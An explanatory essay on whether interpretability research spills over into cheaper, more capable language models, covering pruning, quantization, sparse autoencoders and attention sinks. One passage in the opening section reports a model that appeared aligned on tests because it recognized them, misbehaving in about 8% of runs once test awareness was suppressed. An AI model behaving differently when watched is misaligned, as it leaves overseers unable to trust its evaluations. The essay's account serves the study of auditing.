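# Does interpretability research make AI models cheaper and more capable?

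## What does it mean for an interpretability finding to improve a model?

A neural network stores what it has learned in a very large set of numbers, called weights, which a training procedure adjusts until the network's outputs are right. An engineer can learn almost nothing about how the network reaches an answer by reading its weights. Interpretability is the field that tries to explain how it does. Researchers record the intermediate numbers a network computes between input and output, called activations, switch off parts of the network, and look for the steps that produce a given behaviour.

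Much of this work has a safety motive. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021), an early and influential text from the AI company Anthropic, expresses the hope that such work will help explain the safety problems of existing models and perhaps anticipate those of future ones. But someone who knows which parts of a model contribute to its output can also delete the rest. A gain in capability or efficiency from research done for another purpose, here safety, is a spillover, which some writers call a "capability externality". Judging how much spillover there has been requires knowing what the findings are about, which today is nearly always the transformer, the design behind current language models.

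### One token's path through a transformer

A language model cuts text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and predicts which token comes next. In the text "The official language of France is", the last token is "is". The model looks this token up in a table and retrieves a vector, its embedding, which has hundreds of entries in a small model and can have tens of thousands in a large one. The embedding is the start of the token's residual stream, which every layer reads from and adds to. At any depth, the stream is the sum of the embedding and everything the layers have added so far. A layer can remove earlier content only by adding the negative of that content, and Elhage and colleagues saw hints that some components do this.

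Each layer adds to the stream twice. If x is the stream on entry, then

x_mid = x + attention(x)

x_next = x_mid + feedforward(x_mid)

with a rescaling step left out, as Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Locate, Steer, and Improve*, a survey of practical uses of interpretability, also leave it out.

The attention step consists of many attention heads running in parallel, and only these heads move information from one token to another. A head computes a query from the stream of "is", and a key and a value from the stream of every token so far. The match between the query and each key determines how much weight that token gets, and the weights sum to one. The head then multiplies the weighted mix of values by another matrix and adds the result to the stream of "is". Separate sets of parameters determine where a head reads from and what it copies, so researchers can often describe roughly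 what a head does.

The feed-forward step then works on each token alone. One matrix turns the stream into a long list of neuron activations, each large when some pattern is present, and another matrix adds a matching vector back for every active neuron. Zhang and colleagues describe an experiment on facts such as the city where the Space Needle stands. Researchers scrambled the subject's name, restored single internal states from a clean run, and checked which ones brought the right answer back. Feed-forward layers at the subject's tokens retrieved the fact, and attention in later layers carried it to the last token. After the final layer, an unembedding matrix converts the stream of "is" into a score for every token in the vocabulary, and "French" should have the highest score.

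The model then appends "French" and runs again for the next token. *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (2024) explains that at each step, every head reads from all the positions so far. Because heads don't read from later positions, the keys and values of old tokens never change, so the software stores them in a key-value cache instead of recomputing them. This saves time but uses memory. If a model has 50 layers and each stores 8,000 numbers for keys and 8,000 for values per token, the cache holds 800,000 numbers per token. At two bytes a number, a document of 100,000 tokens takes up about 160 gigabytes. Many current models share keys and values between heads to reduce the memory needed.

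Because each part of the network only adds its output to a sum, a researcher can remove one part's contribution and the rest of the network still runs. This structure also lets researchers draw the model as a graph of parts and connections. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) defines a circuit as a sparse subgraph responsible for a given behaviour.

### Four tools

Ablation means switching off part of a model. The researcher replaces the output of a head, neuron or layer with zero or with its average, runs the model again, and measures how far the score or the probability of the right answer falls. This gives direct causal evidence, which most other methods do not, but it is slow. Testing each head separately in a model with 50 layers of 64 heads takes 3,200 extra runs for every input. Faster methods rank parts by the size of their activations or by gradients (how sensitive the output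 is to a small change in the part). Zhang and colleagues recommend using such rankings to make a shortlist, because a large activation may have no effect if a later layer cancels it.

A probe is a small classifier that a researcher trains on a frozen model's activations. If a probe can tell true statements from false ones using the residual stream at layer 20, then that layer contains information about truth, but the model may not use it. Saphra and Wiegreffe (2024) recall in *Mechanistic?* that, without proper experimental design, many probing methods appeared to extract more information from random embeddings than from trained ones.

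Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) address a different obstacle, which is that single neurons rarely stand for single things. A network represents more concepts than it has neurons by storing them as overlapping directions, so one neuron may respond to several unrelated topics. An SAE is a second, smaller network that rewrites an activation vector h as a combination of a few directions from a large learned dictionary. It encodes h as a list z,

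z = σ(W_enc h + b_enc)

where σ is a function that sets most entries to zero, and rebuilds h as a bias plus a weighted sum of directions:

ĥ = b_dec + Σ_f z_f d_f

Each direction d_f is a feature, and z_f is its strength on the current input. Training minimizes ‖h − ĥ‖² + λ‖z‖₁, where the first term penalizes reconstruction error and the second penalizes using many features at once. The dictionary typically has 16 to 128 times as many features as the vector has dimensions, and researchers usually train a separate SAE for each layer, so the method takes a lot of compute on large models. The rebuilt vector also never exactly matches the original. Small errors can accumulate in later layers, and an explanation in terms of features then partly describes the SAE rather than the model.

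Steering adds a vector to a model's activations while it runs, to change its behaviour in a particular way. The vector may come from an SAE feature, a probe, or the average difference in activations between two sets of inputs.

### What counts as an improvement

Interpretability tools can be useful without improving the model. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Google DeepMind mechanistic interpretability team, 2025) describes a case from Anthropic in which Claude Sonnet 4.5 showed misaligned behaviour in 0% of runs on existing tests, but had become good at recognizing tests. When Anthropic's researchers subtracted a vector for awareness of being tested, the rate rose to roughly 8%. This improved the audit, which is an intended use of interpretability, but left the model itself unchanged.

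An interpretability finding can make a model more efficient, so that it performs as well with less memory, computation or time, or it can improve the model's results on benchmarks or in real use. Efficiency gains can be turned into performance gains to some extent, and vice versa. For example, a company that halves the cost of running a model can spend the saving on a bigger one. In practice, efficiency gains usually come with some loss of performance. Removing a quarter of a model's weights usually lowers its accuracy, so the test of a method is whether another way of removing a quarter of the weights would lower it less.

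A finding can lead to either kind of gain through direct use, diagnosis or inspiration. In direct use, engineers use the finding to choose what to cut or change. For example, they compare the residual stream before and after each layer, and delete the layers that barely alter it. In diagnosis, the finding exposes a fault that somebody then repairs. Researchers have used influence functions, which estimate how much each training example affects a prediction, to find mislabelled training data, and raised accuracy by fixing it. Inspiration is a looser connection, in which the finding suggests a new design. *Interpretability Can Be Actionable* (Orgad, Barez and colleagues, 2026) credits induction heads, attention heads that find an earlier occurrence of the current token and copy what followed it, with shaping the later Mamba architecture. Direct use is the easiest to check, because one can replace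 the choice based on the finding with a random one and compare the results. Inspiration can't be tested this way, so the only evidence is the record of what the designers read and wrote.

A claimed gain should pass three tests, drawn mostly from Orgad and colleagues' criteria for useful interpretability. The first is whether the method beats a simple baseline. Orgad and colleagues complain that the field has been "grading on a curve" by comparing interpretability methods only with one another, when it should compare them with ordinary techniques such as prompting and fine-tuning (further training on examples of the desired behaviour). The DeepMind team, for example, predicted that probes built on SAE features would outperform ordinary probes on unfamiliar data, but they mostly did not.

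One test of an improvement is whether the gain holds in large current models. Elhage and colleagues studied transformers with at most two layers and no feed-forward steps, at a time when GPT-3 had 96 layers. Starting with small models is sensible, but a technique that saves 30% in a toy model may save nothing in a deployed one, or may break something the toy model never had.

An interpretability finding can be credited with an improvement only if it came before the improvement, rather than explaining it afterwards. Many machine learning methods were found by trial and error and later explained by someone else. Orgad and colleagues define the relevant actions as decisions "that would not have been taken otherwise", which is a demanding standard because it also rules out gains that other people would soon have found another way. A later explanation can still help engineers refine the method.

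People who apply these questions to the same evidence disagree. Some claim that interpretability has already contributed enough to cheaper and more capable models that safety researchers should count this as a real downside of their work. Others claim that the contribution is marginal, and that nearly all the gains came from scale and ordinary engineering, or would have come from them anyway.

### How much does the word cover?

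Some of this disagreement is about what "interpretability" includes. Elhage and colleagues use "mechanistic interpretability" in a strict sense, to mean trying to reverse engineer a network, much as a programmer might turn a compiled program back into readable source code. Saphra and Wiegreffe find four meanings of the term in use. Two are technical, a narrow one that requires causal mechanisms inside the network and a broad one that includes any research describing a model's internals. The other two refer to communities of researchers. An even stricter technical usage requires the complete causal path from input to output. The discovery of induction heads alone would not qualify under that usage, because it covers only one component of the path.

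Which of the examples above count as interpretability depends on the definition. Deleting layers that barely change the residual stream requires measuring the model's internals but not explaining any mechanism, so it counts only under the broad definition. Influence functions connect a prediction to training data without describing the steps in between, so they count only under a still broader definition, such as Orgad and colleagues' criterion that the work aims to explain or analyse a model. Only the induction heads example comes from reverse engineering, and its causal link to the gain is the hardest of the three to establish.

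The best systematic evidence uses a very wide definition of improvement. *From Insights to Actions* (Mosbach, Gautam et al., 2024) examined how interpretability and analysis work influenced natural language processing, the study of language by computer. It used a citation graph of more than 185,000 papers around two leading conferences and a survey of 138 researchers and practitioners. Most respondents agreed that progress over the previous five years would have been slower without such work, though not impossible. Those who worked on interpretability rated its effect lower than outsiders did. 31% of respondents called it unimportant for engineering large language models.

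The citation data can support either side. Among papers from outside the field that interpretability and analysis work had strongly influenced (according to an automatic label from the search engine Semantic Scholar), over 33% proposed new methods. But 28 of the 50 most-cited outside papers showed no strong influence from any such work. The first figure is also weaker evidence about research on model internals than it seems. Mosbach and colleagues illustrate it with new prompting methods that cite an analysis of the worked examples in prompts, and with methods for reducing bias that cite datasets of stereotypes. Researchers can produce both that analysis and those datasets without examining a model's internals. The study therefore supports the view that analysis in general contributes to new methods, but provides very little support for any view about circuits.

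Motive complicates the count further, because a gain is a spillover from safety research only if the research was done for safety. Saphra and Wiegreffe trace two communities: academic language researchers, who were publishing analyses of neural models by 2016, and a group that calls its work mechanistic, which came largely out of AI safety, moved from image models to language models in 2021, and often reinvented methods the academics already had. If an academic study of attention leads to a faster model, that is a gain from interpretability but not from safety research. The distinction has since become less clear on the safety side too. The DeepMind team gave up complete reverse engineering as its goal and, when it considered whether its new programme was still mechanistic interpretability, said that it was "something broader" and that the label didn't matter. That seems right for the team's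 own purposes, but the label does matter for counting spillovers, since a gain from this broader work would count as a safety spillover on one definition and wouldn't count as mechanistic interpretability on another.

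## Does knowing what the parts do help to prune and compress a model?

Every weight in a language model takes up memory and adds computation each time the model produces a token, so companies that run these models want them small. They can prune a trained model, which means removing weights, heads or layers, or quantize it, which means storing its numbers with fewer bits. Interpretability could help engineers choose what to remove or store less precisely, but they mostly measure how much a part matters and ignore what it does. Gupta (2026), in *Capability-Guided Compression*, calls this the "capability-blind compression problem" and blames it for some of the damage that compression does. There is little evidence that knowing what the parts do would lead to better choices.

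### Cutting attention heads

Michel, Levy and Neubig (2019), in *Are Sixteen Heads Really Better than One?*, switched off attention heads one at a time in two trained models. One translated English into French and had 16 heads in each of the six layers that read the source sentence. Removing a head changed translation quality by a statistically significant amount for only 8 of those 96 heads, and 4 of those 8 removals improved it.

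This doesn't mean that 88 heads can go at once. If two heads do the same job, the model can spare either one but not both. Michel and colleagues therefore ranked all the heads and removed them cumulatively, 10% at a time. For the ranking, they multiplied each head's output by a mask ξ, which equals 1 in the intact model, and computed

I_h = E |∂L/∂ξ_h|

where L is the model's loss (its prediction error). The score is the average size of a gradient, and one forward and backward pass per example gives it for every head. The translation model lost 20% of its heads without noticeable harm. BERT, a Google language model that the team had fine-tuned to judge whether one sentence follows from another, lost 40%. Beyond those points performance dropped sharply. With half its heads gone, BERT ran up to 17.5% faster on large batches but only 1.9% faster on single inputs, and half is already more than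 it could lose for free.

This procedure doesn't use any information about what a head does. Michel and colleagues point out that their score is equivalent to one from a 2017 pruning paper, part of a literature that goes back to 1990.

Voita, Talbot and colleagues (2019), in *Analyzing Multi-Head Self-Attention*, came closer to using knowledge of what the parts do. They first worked out what the important heads in a translation model did. Some pointed to the neighbouring word at least 90% of the time. Others linked a verb to its subject or object more accurately than a rule based on typical word distance. One head in the first layer pointed to the rarest words in the sentence.

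Then they pruned. They multiplied each head's output by a gate that could be open or closed, and continued training with a penalty on open gates:

loss = translation loss + λ × Σ_h P(gate h is open)

A larger λ closes more gates and so removes more heads. Removing 38 of the 48 heads that read the source sentence in an English–Russian model lowered its BLEU score by 0.15. BLEU measures overlap with human translations, and the full model scored about 30. On film subtitles, which are easier to translate, a model that kept 4 of these heads stayed within 0.25 BLEU of the full model. The heads with clear roles were removed last, and a model with 17 heads left still had every role the team had identified.

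Voita and colleagues found that the interpretable heads were also the important ones. But the gates selected heads without using any information about their roles, so the experiment doesn't show whether somebody who knew the roles would have pruned better than the penalty did. The role descriptions explain afterwards why the remaining heads were kept.

They also found that training a large model and pruning it worked better than training a small one from scratch, a practical lesson that requires no interpretability. A small model trained from scratch with the same heads that pruning had left scored lower than the pruned model (28.41 against 28.90 BLEU for the smallest version).

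Later work has mostly refined these findings. *Specialization of softmax attention heads* (2026) studies a simplified mathematical model of attention in which the input has F hidden features and the layer has H heads. In this model, about H − F heads can be removed, leaving roughly one per feature. *A Capacity-Based Rationale for Multi-Head Attention* (2025) finds that spreading a layer's capacity over several heads reduces interference, but that heads that are too small can't represent the relations they need. *Garbage Attention in Large Language Models* (2026) proposes pruning heads based on their behaviour, specifically whether they attend mostly to the first token (an attention sink). Removing these heads has little effect on accuracy, at least in deeper layers. In early layers the pattern differs from model to model.

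### Cutting whole layers

Removing a whole layer is simpler than removing scattered heads, and it reliably saves time. Men, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *ShortGPT*, compared the residual stream before and after each layer. Their Block Influence score for layer i is

BI_i = 1 − E[cos(x_i, x_{i+1})]

where the average runs over the tokens of some sample text. The cosine is 1 when two vectors point in the same direction, so a layer that hardly turns the stream scores near zero. The team deleted the lowest-scoring layers and did no retraining. The table gives their results for Llama-2-7B, a model from Meta with 7 billion weights, after each method had removed about 27% of it.

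| Method | Exam questions (MMLU) | One-sentence summaries (XSum) | Average of 13 benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intact model | 45.39 | 19.40 | 47.78 |
| LLM-Pruner (uses gradients) | 23.33 | 11.51 | 34.78 |
| SliceGPT (shortens the vectors) | 28.92 | 4.89 | 32.84 |
| LaCo (merges similar layers) | 26.45 | 15.64 | 38.41 |
| ShortGPT | 43.96 | 0.67 | 41.24 |

MMLU offers four choices per question, so guessing scores about 25. ShortGPT is the only method in the table that keeps most of the model's MMLU score, and it has the best average. However, it nearly eliminates the model's ability to write a summary, which isn't apparent from the average. This is probably because a multiple-choice answer needs only one good token, while a summary needs dozens in a row and errors build up. The larger Llama-2-13B held up better, with its summary score falling from 23.45 to 17.59. The comparison also slightly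 disadvantages LLM-Pruner, which normally includes some training after pruning. Men and colleagues left that training out to put all the methods on the same footing.

Most current models rescale the stream before each layer reads it. In these models the stream grows with depth, so a late layer adds relatively little to what is already there, which may explain why some layers do so little. If so, the last layer should be the most dispensable, but it isn't. Deleting it from Llama-2-7B raised perplexity from 7.60 to 13.37. (Perplexity is roughly the number of equally likely tokens the model is choosing between, so lower is better.) Deleting only that layer's attention step gave 7.65, and deleting only its feed-forward step gave 12.35. Men and colleagues infer that the final feed-forward step helps turn the stream into token scores. Here pruning helped the researchers understand the model, rather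 than the other way around.

*The Unreasonable Ineffectiveness of the Deeper Layers* (2024), by Gromov and colleagues, added a repair step. The team removed a block of adjacent layers, chosen by similarity, then fine-tuned the model briefly to "heal" it. According to the published abstract, some common open-weight models lost very little performance on question-answering benchmarks until up to half their layers were gone. In Llama-2-70B, accuracy held until somewhere between 40% and 50% of the layers were removed, then dropped abruptly. But the healed model's loss on ordinary text rose slowly and smoothly up to at least 80% removal. Gromov et al. suggest that current training may make poor use of the deeper layers, or that the shallow layers may hold much of the knowledge.

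The more telling result for compression is that, after healing, deleting layers from the next-to-last one backwards worked nearly as well as choosing them by similarity. Men and colleagues found something similar without healing. Ranking layers by depth did well on MMLU, though it hurt perplexity. An engineer can therefore get most of the benefit by choosing layers by position, without examining activations.

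How a pruned model is retrained can matter as much as which layers are removed. *Reassessing Layer Pruning in LLMs* (2024) removed a quarter of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and compared ways of retraining the rest. Retraining the output matrix and the last of the remaining layers gave an average accuracy of 51.1% on eight benchmarks, and also retraining one more layer raised that to 55.4%.

Whether a layer is redundant may also depend on how redundancy is measured. *Does the VGGT Family Need All Its Layers?* (2026) cites a study by Kim and colleagues from the same year, in which the layers that looked redundant in Llama and Qwen models changed substantially with the calibration objective, the quantity the pruning method tries to preserve on sample text. A layer that doesn't help a model answer exam questions may still be useful for other tasks.

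The savings are modest. When Men and colleagues removed 5 of the 32 layers from a quantized Llama-2-7B, the model ran 10% faster and its MMLU score stayed at 43.17, but its perplexity rose from 8.03 to 11.42.

### Outliers and rounding

Looking inside the model has helped more clearly with quantization. An 8-bit format can store the whole numbers from −127 to 127. To fit a list of activations into it, the software divides each one by a step size and rounds the result. It sets the step size so that the largest value becomes 127.

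This rounding works poorly for large language models because a few positions in their activation vectors hold values far larger than the rest. Suppose one value is 60 and the others lie between −1 and 1. The step is then 60/127, or about 0.47, so the other values can only round to −0.94, −0.47, 0, 0.47 or 0.94. Five levels have to represent nearly everything in the vector. If the software stores the 60 separately, the step for the rest shrinks to 1/127 and they can use all 255 levels.

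LLM.int8() (2022) keeps the outlier positions in 16 bits, multiplies them separately, and uses 8 bits for everything else. SmoothQuant (2023) instead moves the difficulty of quantizing from the activations to the weights, as Gupta describes it. Each activation x is multiplied by a weight w, and (x/s)(s·w) gives the same result for any nonzero s. With s = 10, the outlier falls from 60 to 6, the step falls to about 0.047, and the ordinary values get 43 levels instead of five. The matching weights become ten times larger, which makes them harder to quantize, so s has to balance the two effects. AWQ (2024) quantizes the weights and uses activation statistics to find the ones that need protection, because a rounding error in a weight does more harm when the input it multiplies is large.

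This is diagnosis in the sense used earlier, and it counts as interpretability only under the broad definition. The repair works whether or not anyone knows what the outliers do. It is also hard to count as a spillover from safety research, because its developers were trying to save memory.

However, Gupta reports that Ma and colleagues (2026) found that performance collapsed in several model families with rounding to about 3 bits. They found similar collapses from pruning, at 30–45% when whole components were removed and at 55–65% for individual weights.

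### Choosing single weights

The same attention to input size improves the pruning of individual weights. The oldest rule deletes the smallest weights. Wanda, a method published in 2024, scores the weight from input j to output i as

score = |w_ij| · ‖x_j‖₂

where ‖x_j‖₂ is the norm of input j over some sample text. Take a weight of 0.1 whose input has norm 50, and a weight of 0.8 whose input has norm 1. Their scores are 5 and 0.8. Pruning by size alone would delete the first, although it contributes about six times as much to the output. Wanda needs no retraining and, according to Gupta, performs competitively with half the weights gone.

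Gupte, Zhang and Khalili (2026), in *When Pruning Meets Interpretability*, set out how the common methods relate. Pruning changes a weight matrix by ΔW, and therefore changes the layer's output by ΔW·x. The average squared change is

ε² = E‖ΔW·x‖² = tr(ΔW Σ ΔWᵀ), with Σ = E[x xᵀ]

The diagonal of the matrix Σ shows how large each input is, and the other entries show how the inputs vary together. Pruning by weight size ignores Σ, while Wanda uses only the diagonal. SparseGPT, a 2023 method that takes more compute, approximates the full expression.

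The off-diagonal part can matter. If two inputs always carry the same value and their weights are 1 and −1, their contributions cancel, so deleting both weights leaves the output unchanged. Wanda would still give both weights high scores if the inputs are large.

All of these statistics measure size. Gupta correctly objects that a head doing multi-step reasoning and a head doing simple copying get the same Wanda score if their weights and inputs have the same magnitudes. This is a problem only if pruning by function works better than pruning by size.

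### Compression guided by circuits and features

Researchers have proposed several such measures. Hatefi and colleagues introduced attribution-guided pruning in 2025. *Mechanistic Failure Modes of Weight Pruning in Transformer Language Models* (Faumi and Sumanathilaka, 2026) describes it as a way to keep the subgraph that matters for a task and remove the rest. Attribution means tracing an output backwards and dividing the credit for it among the parts. One attribution technique is layer-wise relevance propagation, which Voita and colleagues used in 2019 to find important attention heads. Task-circuit quantization, also from 2025, applies the idea to rounding. It estimates which weights would hurt a chosen task most if they were rounded, keeps those at higher precision, and stores the others in very few bits.

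Both methods are described in terms of "circuits", but neither requires anyone to understand the algorithm a circuit implements. Their scores are similar in kind to Michel and colleagues' gradient score. The main difference is that they are computed from examples of one task instead of general text. This helps a company that wants a small model for one job, but it doesn't protect abilities that the examples don't use. If these methods work well, a sceptic could fairly attribute the results to the task-specific data, so the right baseline would be an ordinary pruning score computed on the same examples.

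Capability-Guided Compression is a bolder attempt to compress a model according to what its parts do. Gupta trains a sparse autoencoder on the output of each attention head and computes a "capability density" from three quantities: the share of the autoencoder's features that the head uses, how evenly it uses them, and how much the active features overlap between different kinds of text. Heads with high density should tolerate less compression, so the method keeps more of their weights.

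Gupta tested this on GPT-2 Medium, a 2019 model with 355 million weights and 384 heads, by removing half of the weights in the heads' output matrices. Pruning every head equally raised the model's perplexity from 26.68 to 27.57 (lower is better). Pruning the least dense heads hardest raised it to 27.87, and pruning the densest heads hardest raised it to 27.86. Density was therefore not useful for deciding how much to prune each head. It also did not predict how much damage removing a single head would do (the correlation was −0.066 and not significant).

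Density is almost uncorrelated with Wanda scores (−0.054). The paper presents this as its main success, arguing that density must therefore measure something new. But random numbers would also be uncorrelated with Wanda scores. A new signal is useful only if it predicts something, and density didn't in these experiments.

Gupta reports the failure openly and offers three explanations: GPT-2 Medium's heads are too alike, the autoencoders were trained on only 65,536 tokens of text, and perplexity may not reflect a loss of reasoning ability. All three are reasonable but untested, because the paper includes no larger model and no reasoning benchmark. Gupta also reports no results for the method's second stage, an evolutionary search restricted by the density map. As written, the restriction looks odd too, because it caps how much of each head the search may keep but sets no minimum for the dense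 heads it is supposed to protect.

That search builds on EvoPress (2024), which doesn't use any account of what the parts do. EvoPress tries many ways of distributing the cuts, keeps those that work, and mutates them. Its starting point, according to Gupta's summary, is that errors in separate layers don't add up predictably, so a model with a smaller total error across its layers can perform worse than one with a larger total. This is a problem for every method that scores parts one by one, and it would also be a problem for a score derived from interpretability.

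A different line of work suggests that removing the right thing can improve a model. LASER, or layer-selective rank reduction, appeared in 2023. Any weight matrix is a sum of simple patterns ordered by strength:

W = σ₁u₁v₁ᵀ + σ₂u₂v₂ᵀ + …, with σ₁ ≥ σ₂ ≥ …

LASER keeps only the strongest terms of a selected matrix. In a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix, keeping 40 terms reduces about 16.8 million numbers to about 330,000. Accuracy rose on some question-answering tasks after such a cut, perhaps because the weak terms had been adding noise. Michel and colleagues found a smaller effect of this kind in 2019, with the four heads whose removal improved translation.

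LASER chooses which matrix to reduce, and by how much, by trying options and checking accuracy, so the gain comes from the search and any explanation of the noise comes later. The models it improved are several generations old. A newer model may have no matrix whose reduction improves accuracy, or a different one for every task, and finding out would take a new search. When applied across a whole model, low-rank reduction behaves like any other compression. Gupta cites Ma and colleagues as finding that performance collapses once it has removed between 16% and 40% of the model, depending on the strategy.

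### What pruning does to known circuits

The best argument for function-aware pruning comes from studies of the damage that ordinary pruning does. Faumi and Sumanathilaka studied a previously mapped circuit in GPT-2 small. Given "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", the model should continue with "Mary". The circuit uses 26 of the model's 144 attention heads. Some detect that "John" occurs twice, others suppress it, and a group called Name Movers copies the remaining name to the output. The intact model prefers the right name 94.8% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

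The team made twelve pruned versions of the model by removing 30%, 50% or 70% of its heads or feed-forward neurons, chosen by size or at random, without retraining. Removing the 30% of heads with the smallest weights gave the best perplexity of the twelve, 23.37 against 11.54 for the intact model. But it also removed 10 of the circuit's 26 heads and cut accuracy to 51.4%, about chance. The heads that write the circuit's answer have small weights, so pruning by size removes them early.

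Pruning 30% of the neurons by size left all 26 heads in place, but accuracy fell to 17.7%, far below chance. The Name Movers still copied a name, but usually the wrong one. One of them now gave 65% of its attention to "John" and 5% to "Mary". Faumi and Sumanathilaka think that the missing neurons had supplied the information those heads use to find the right name. An engineer who checked only whether the circuit's heads were still present would have missed the failure.

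They also argue that perplexity doesn't reveal the problem. The model with the inverted circuit had a perplexity of 74.6, while a model with 30% of its heads removed at random had a worse perplexity, 140.1, but did better on the names. Perplexity can therefore rank badly damaged models in the wrong order, but this doesn't show that a model with good perplexity can have an inverted circuit. A perplexity of 74.6 is more than six times the original value, and no company would deploy such a model.

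The experiment has other weaknesses. It used only one random seed. Random pruning removed the same share of heads from every layer, whereas size-based pruning could remove heads mostly from a few layers, so the comparison doesn't separate the effect of how heads were chosen from the effect of how the removals were spread across layers. The paper's explanation of the inversion also depends on pruning having removed the largest neurons, but according to its methods section, pruning removed the smallest.

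A second circuit, which completes phrases such as "from the year 1732 to the year 17" with a later year, relies mainly on feed-forward layers. On this task, removing 30% of the neurons by size left accuracy at 0.2%, while removing 30% of the heads left it at 66.1%. Which parts are safe to cut therefore depends on the behaviour one wants to keep, and one can't identify them from a general statistic. The obvious next experiment is to protect the known circuit heads, cut the same amount elsewhere, and test whether the model is better overall. Faumi and Sumanathilaka propose circuit analysis for checking compressed models but don't test it as a way to compress them.

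### What pruning does to interpretability tools

Compression can also break interpretability tools. Companies usually train sparse autoencoders on the full model and may then deploy a pruned version of it. Gupte and colleagues pruned half the weights in each of four models, which originally had between 70 million and 9 billion weights, and ran existing autoencoders for the full models on the pruned models' activations.

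Pruning by size did the most harm. One of the paper's tests measures whether switching off selected features still removes a false association, such as one between gender and profession. In Gemma-2-2B, a small model from Google, the score fell from 0.284 to 0.182 after pruning by size, to 0.250 after Wanda and to 0.230 after SparseGPT. In theory, SparseGPT should preserve the features best, and the paper ranks it first in its text, but Wanda does best on most measures in the two Gemma models.

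Summary scores again understate the damage. In the middle layers of the same model, pruning by size lowered a standard measure of reconstruction quality only from 0.989 to 0.964, but the score for removing false associations fell by more than half, from 0.305 to 0.130. A safety team that relies on features to monitor or edit a model would need to test them again after compression, both by intervening on them and by measuring reconstruction.

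Gupte and colleagues also used their diagnosis to decide how much to prune each layer. Pruning degraded the autoencoders most in the middle layers, although it directly disturbed those layers least. They suspect that damage from earlier layers accumulates there, so they pruned the early layers lightly, starting at 20%, and raised the rate to 60% in later layers. With the average still at 50%, perplexity on Gemma-2-2B fell from 212 to 148 with Wanda and from 141 to 98 with SparseGPT.

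This is the best example here of an efficiency gain from an interpretability measurement, tested against a real baseline. The result is preliminary, as the authors say. It covers one model, whose perplexity remains very high even after the improvement, and it includes no comparison with OWL, an existing method that sets each layer's rate from its share of activation outliers. Its rule, to spare the early layers and cut the later ones, is also close to what the layer-deletion studies found in 2024 without training autoencoders.

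## Have findings about attention made long inputs cheaper?

A model's weights take up the same memory however much text it reads, but its key-value cache grows with every token, and for long inputs the cache can become the bigger problem. *Understanding Transformers and Attention Mechanisms* (2026) gives its size as 2 × layers × heads × tokens × head size × the size of one number, where the 2 stands for one key and one value. Take a model with 80 layers, 8 key-value heads per layer, a head size of 128 and 2 bytes per number. Each token adds

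2 × 80 × 8 × 128 × 2 bytes = 327,680 bytes

to the cache, or about 0.33 MB, so an input of 128,000 tokens needs about 42 GB. Every conversation needs its own cache, so ten users with inputs of this length would need 420 GB.

A model of this size typically has 64 attention heads per layer, and each group of eight shares one set of keys and values, which is called grouped-query attention. Without this sharing, the 42 GB cache would take about 336 GB. Engineers can share keys and values without knowing what any head does, so any savings from understanding attention have to be measured against the eightfold reduction that ordinary engineering already provides.

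### Why the first token gets so much attention

The obvious way to limit the cache is to keep only the most recent tokens. With a window of 1,024 tokens, the example model's cache would never exceed about 0.34 GB. Xiao, Tian and colleagues (2023), in *Efficient Streaming Language Models with Attention Sinks*, tried this with Llama-2-13B on a book of 65,000 tokens, and the model's perplexity was 5,158, which means it had stopped working. When they kept the first four tokens and the latest 1,020, with the cache the same size, perplexity was 5.40.

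The explanation starts with softmax, the function that turns a head's match scores into attention weights. If s_i is the score of token i, its weight is

p_i = e^(s_i) / Σ_j e^(s_j)

An attention head that links verbs to their subjects has nothing relevant to attend to at most tokens, but its weights must still sum to one. During training, it learns to put the surplus weight on a token that carries little information. The first token suits this role because every later token can attend to it. Xiao and colleagues named such tokens attention sinks.

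When they replaced the four initial tokens with line breaks, perplexity rose only from 5.40 to 5.60, which is evidence that position matters more than meaning. In every layer of Llama-2-7B except the bottom two, the first token of a 4,096-token text often received more than half of the last token's attention. *Attention Sink in Transformers* (Su, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of more than 200 studies, cites a finding that the first token often receives the most attention in 98% of heads in Llama and other widely used models.

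The plain window fails because it drops the first token, which inflates the weights on the others. Suppose a head gives 60% of its weight to the first token and 40% to everything else. When the first token leaves the cache, softmax rescales the remaining weights to sum to one, so each becomes 2.5 times as large. A head that should have contributed very little now adds a much larger mixture of irrelevant tokens to the residual stream, and this happens in most heads at once.

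Sun, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Massive Activations in Large Language Models*, traced the sinks to a few very large numbers in the residual stream. For a short sentence, one layer of Llama-2-7B outputs about 40,000 numbers. At most four of them are very large. The largest is about 2,600, while the median is 0.2. These large numbers appear after the second layer, at the first token and at the first full stop or line break, and always in the same two positions of the token's vector.

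These numbers turn the token into a sink. When the next layer rescales the token's vector, the two huge entries dominate it, so the result is almost the same whatever the word was. The key and value vectors computed from it therefore hardly vary. In the models that Sun and colleagues examined, this key tends to get slightly positive scores while most other scores are negative, so softmax gives the token most of the attention weight. A head that attends to the sink then adds nearly the same vector every time, much like a constant built into the layer.

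Sun and colleagues tested this by overwriting the four numbers. Setting them to zero raised perplexity from 5.47 to infinity and cut average accuracy on five benchmarks from 68.95% to 36.75%. Setting them to their average values left accuracy at 68.94%. The model fails without these numbers, but it doesn't use them to carry information about the text. They also differ from the activation outliers that complicate quantization, which are large at many tokens and occupy other positions in the vector.

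### Keeping four tokens and a window

Xiao and colleagues built a method called StreamingLLM on their observation. It keeps the keys and values of the first four tokens and of a window of recent ones, and discards the rest. It also renumbers the kept tokens consecutively, so that the distances between them never exceed those in the model's training. For example, tokens 0 to 3 and 6 to 8 are treated as tokens 0 to 6. The method needs no retraining, and perplexity stayed stable over 4 million tokens in several model families, including Llama-2 with 70 billion weights.

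The paper's headline speed-up of up to 22.2 times is over a slow method that uses about as much memory as StreamingLLM but recomputes the whole window for every new token. Compared with keeping a full cache, StreamingLLM saves more memory as the text gets longer, because the full cache keeps growing while StreamingLLM's stays the same size.

In exchange, the model loses everything in the middle. *Self-Orchestrating Language Models* (2026) describes the eviction rule as based entirely on position, so it drops sentences regardless of their importance. Xiao and colleagues measured the effect with questions about earlier lines of a text. With a cache of 2,048 tokens, accuracy was 75.3% when the answer lay 1,840 tokens back and zero when it lay 2,300 tokens back. StreamingLLM also did worse on long documents than simply cutting out the middle of the input. On NarrativeQA, a set of questions about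 stories, it scored 11.6, compared with 18.7 when the input was cut to its first and last 1,750 tokens. When the team let StreamingLLM keep 1,750 initial tokens too, it scored 18.2.

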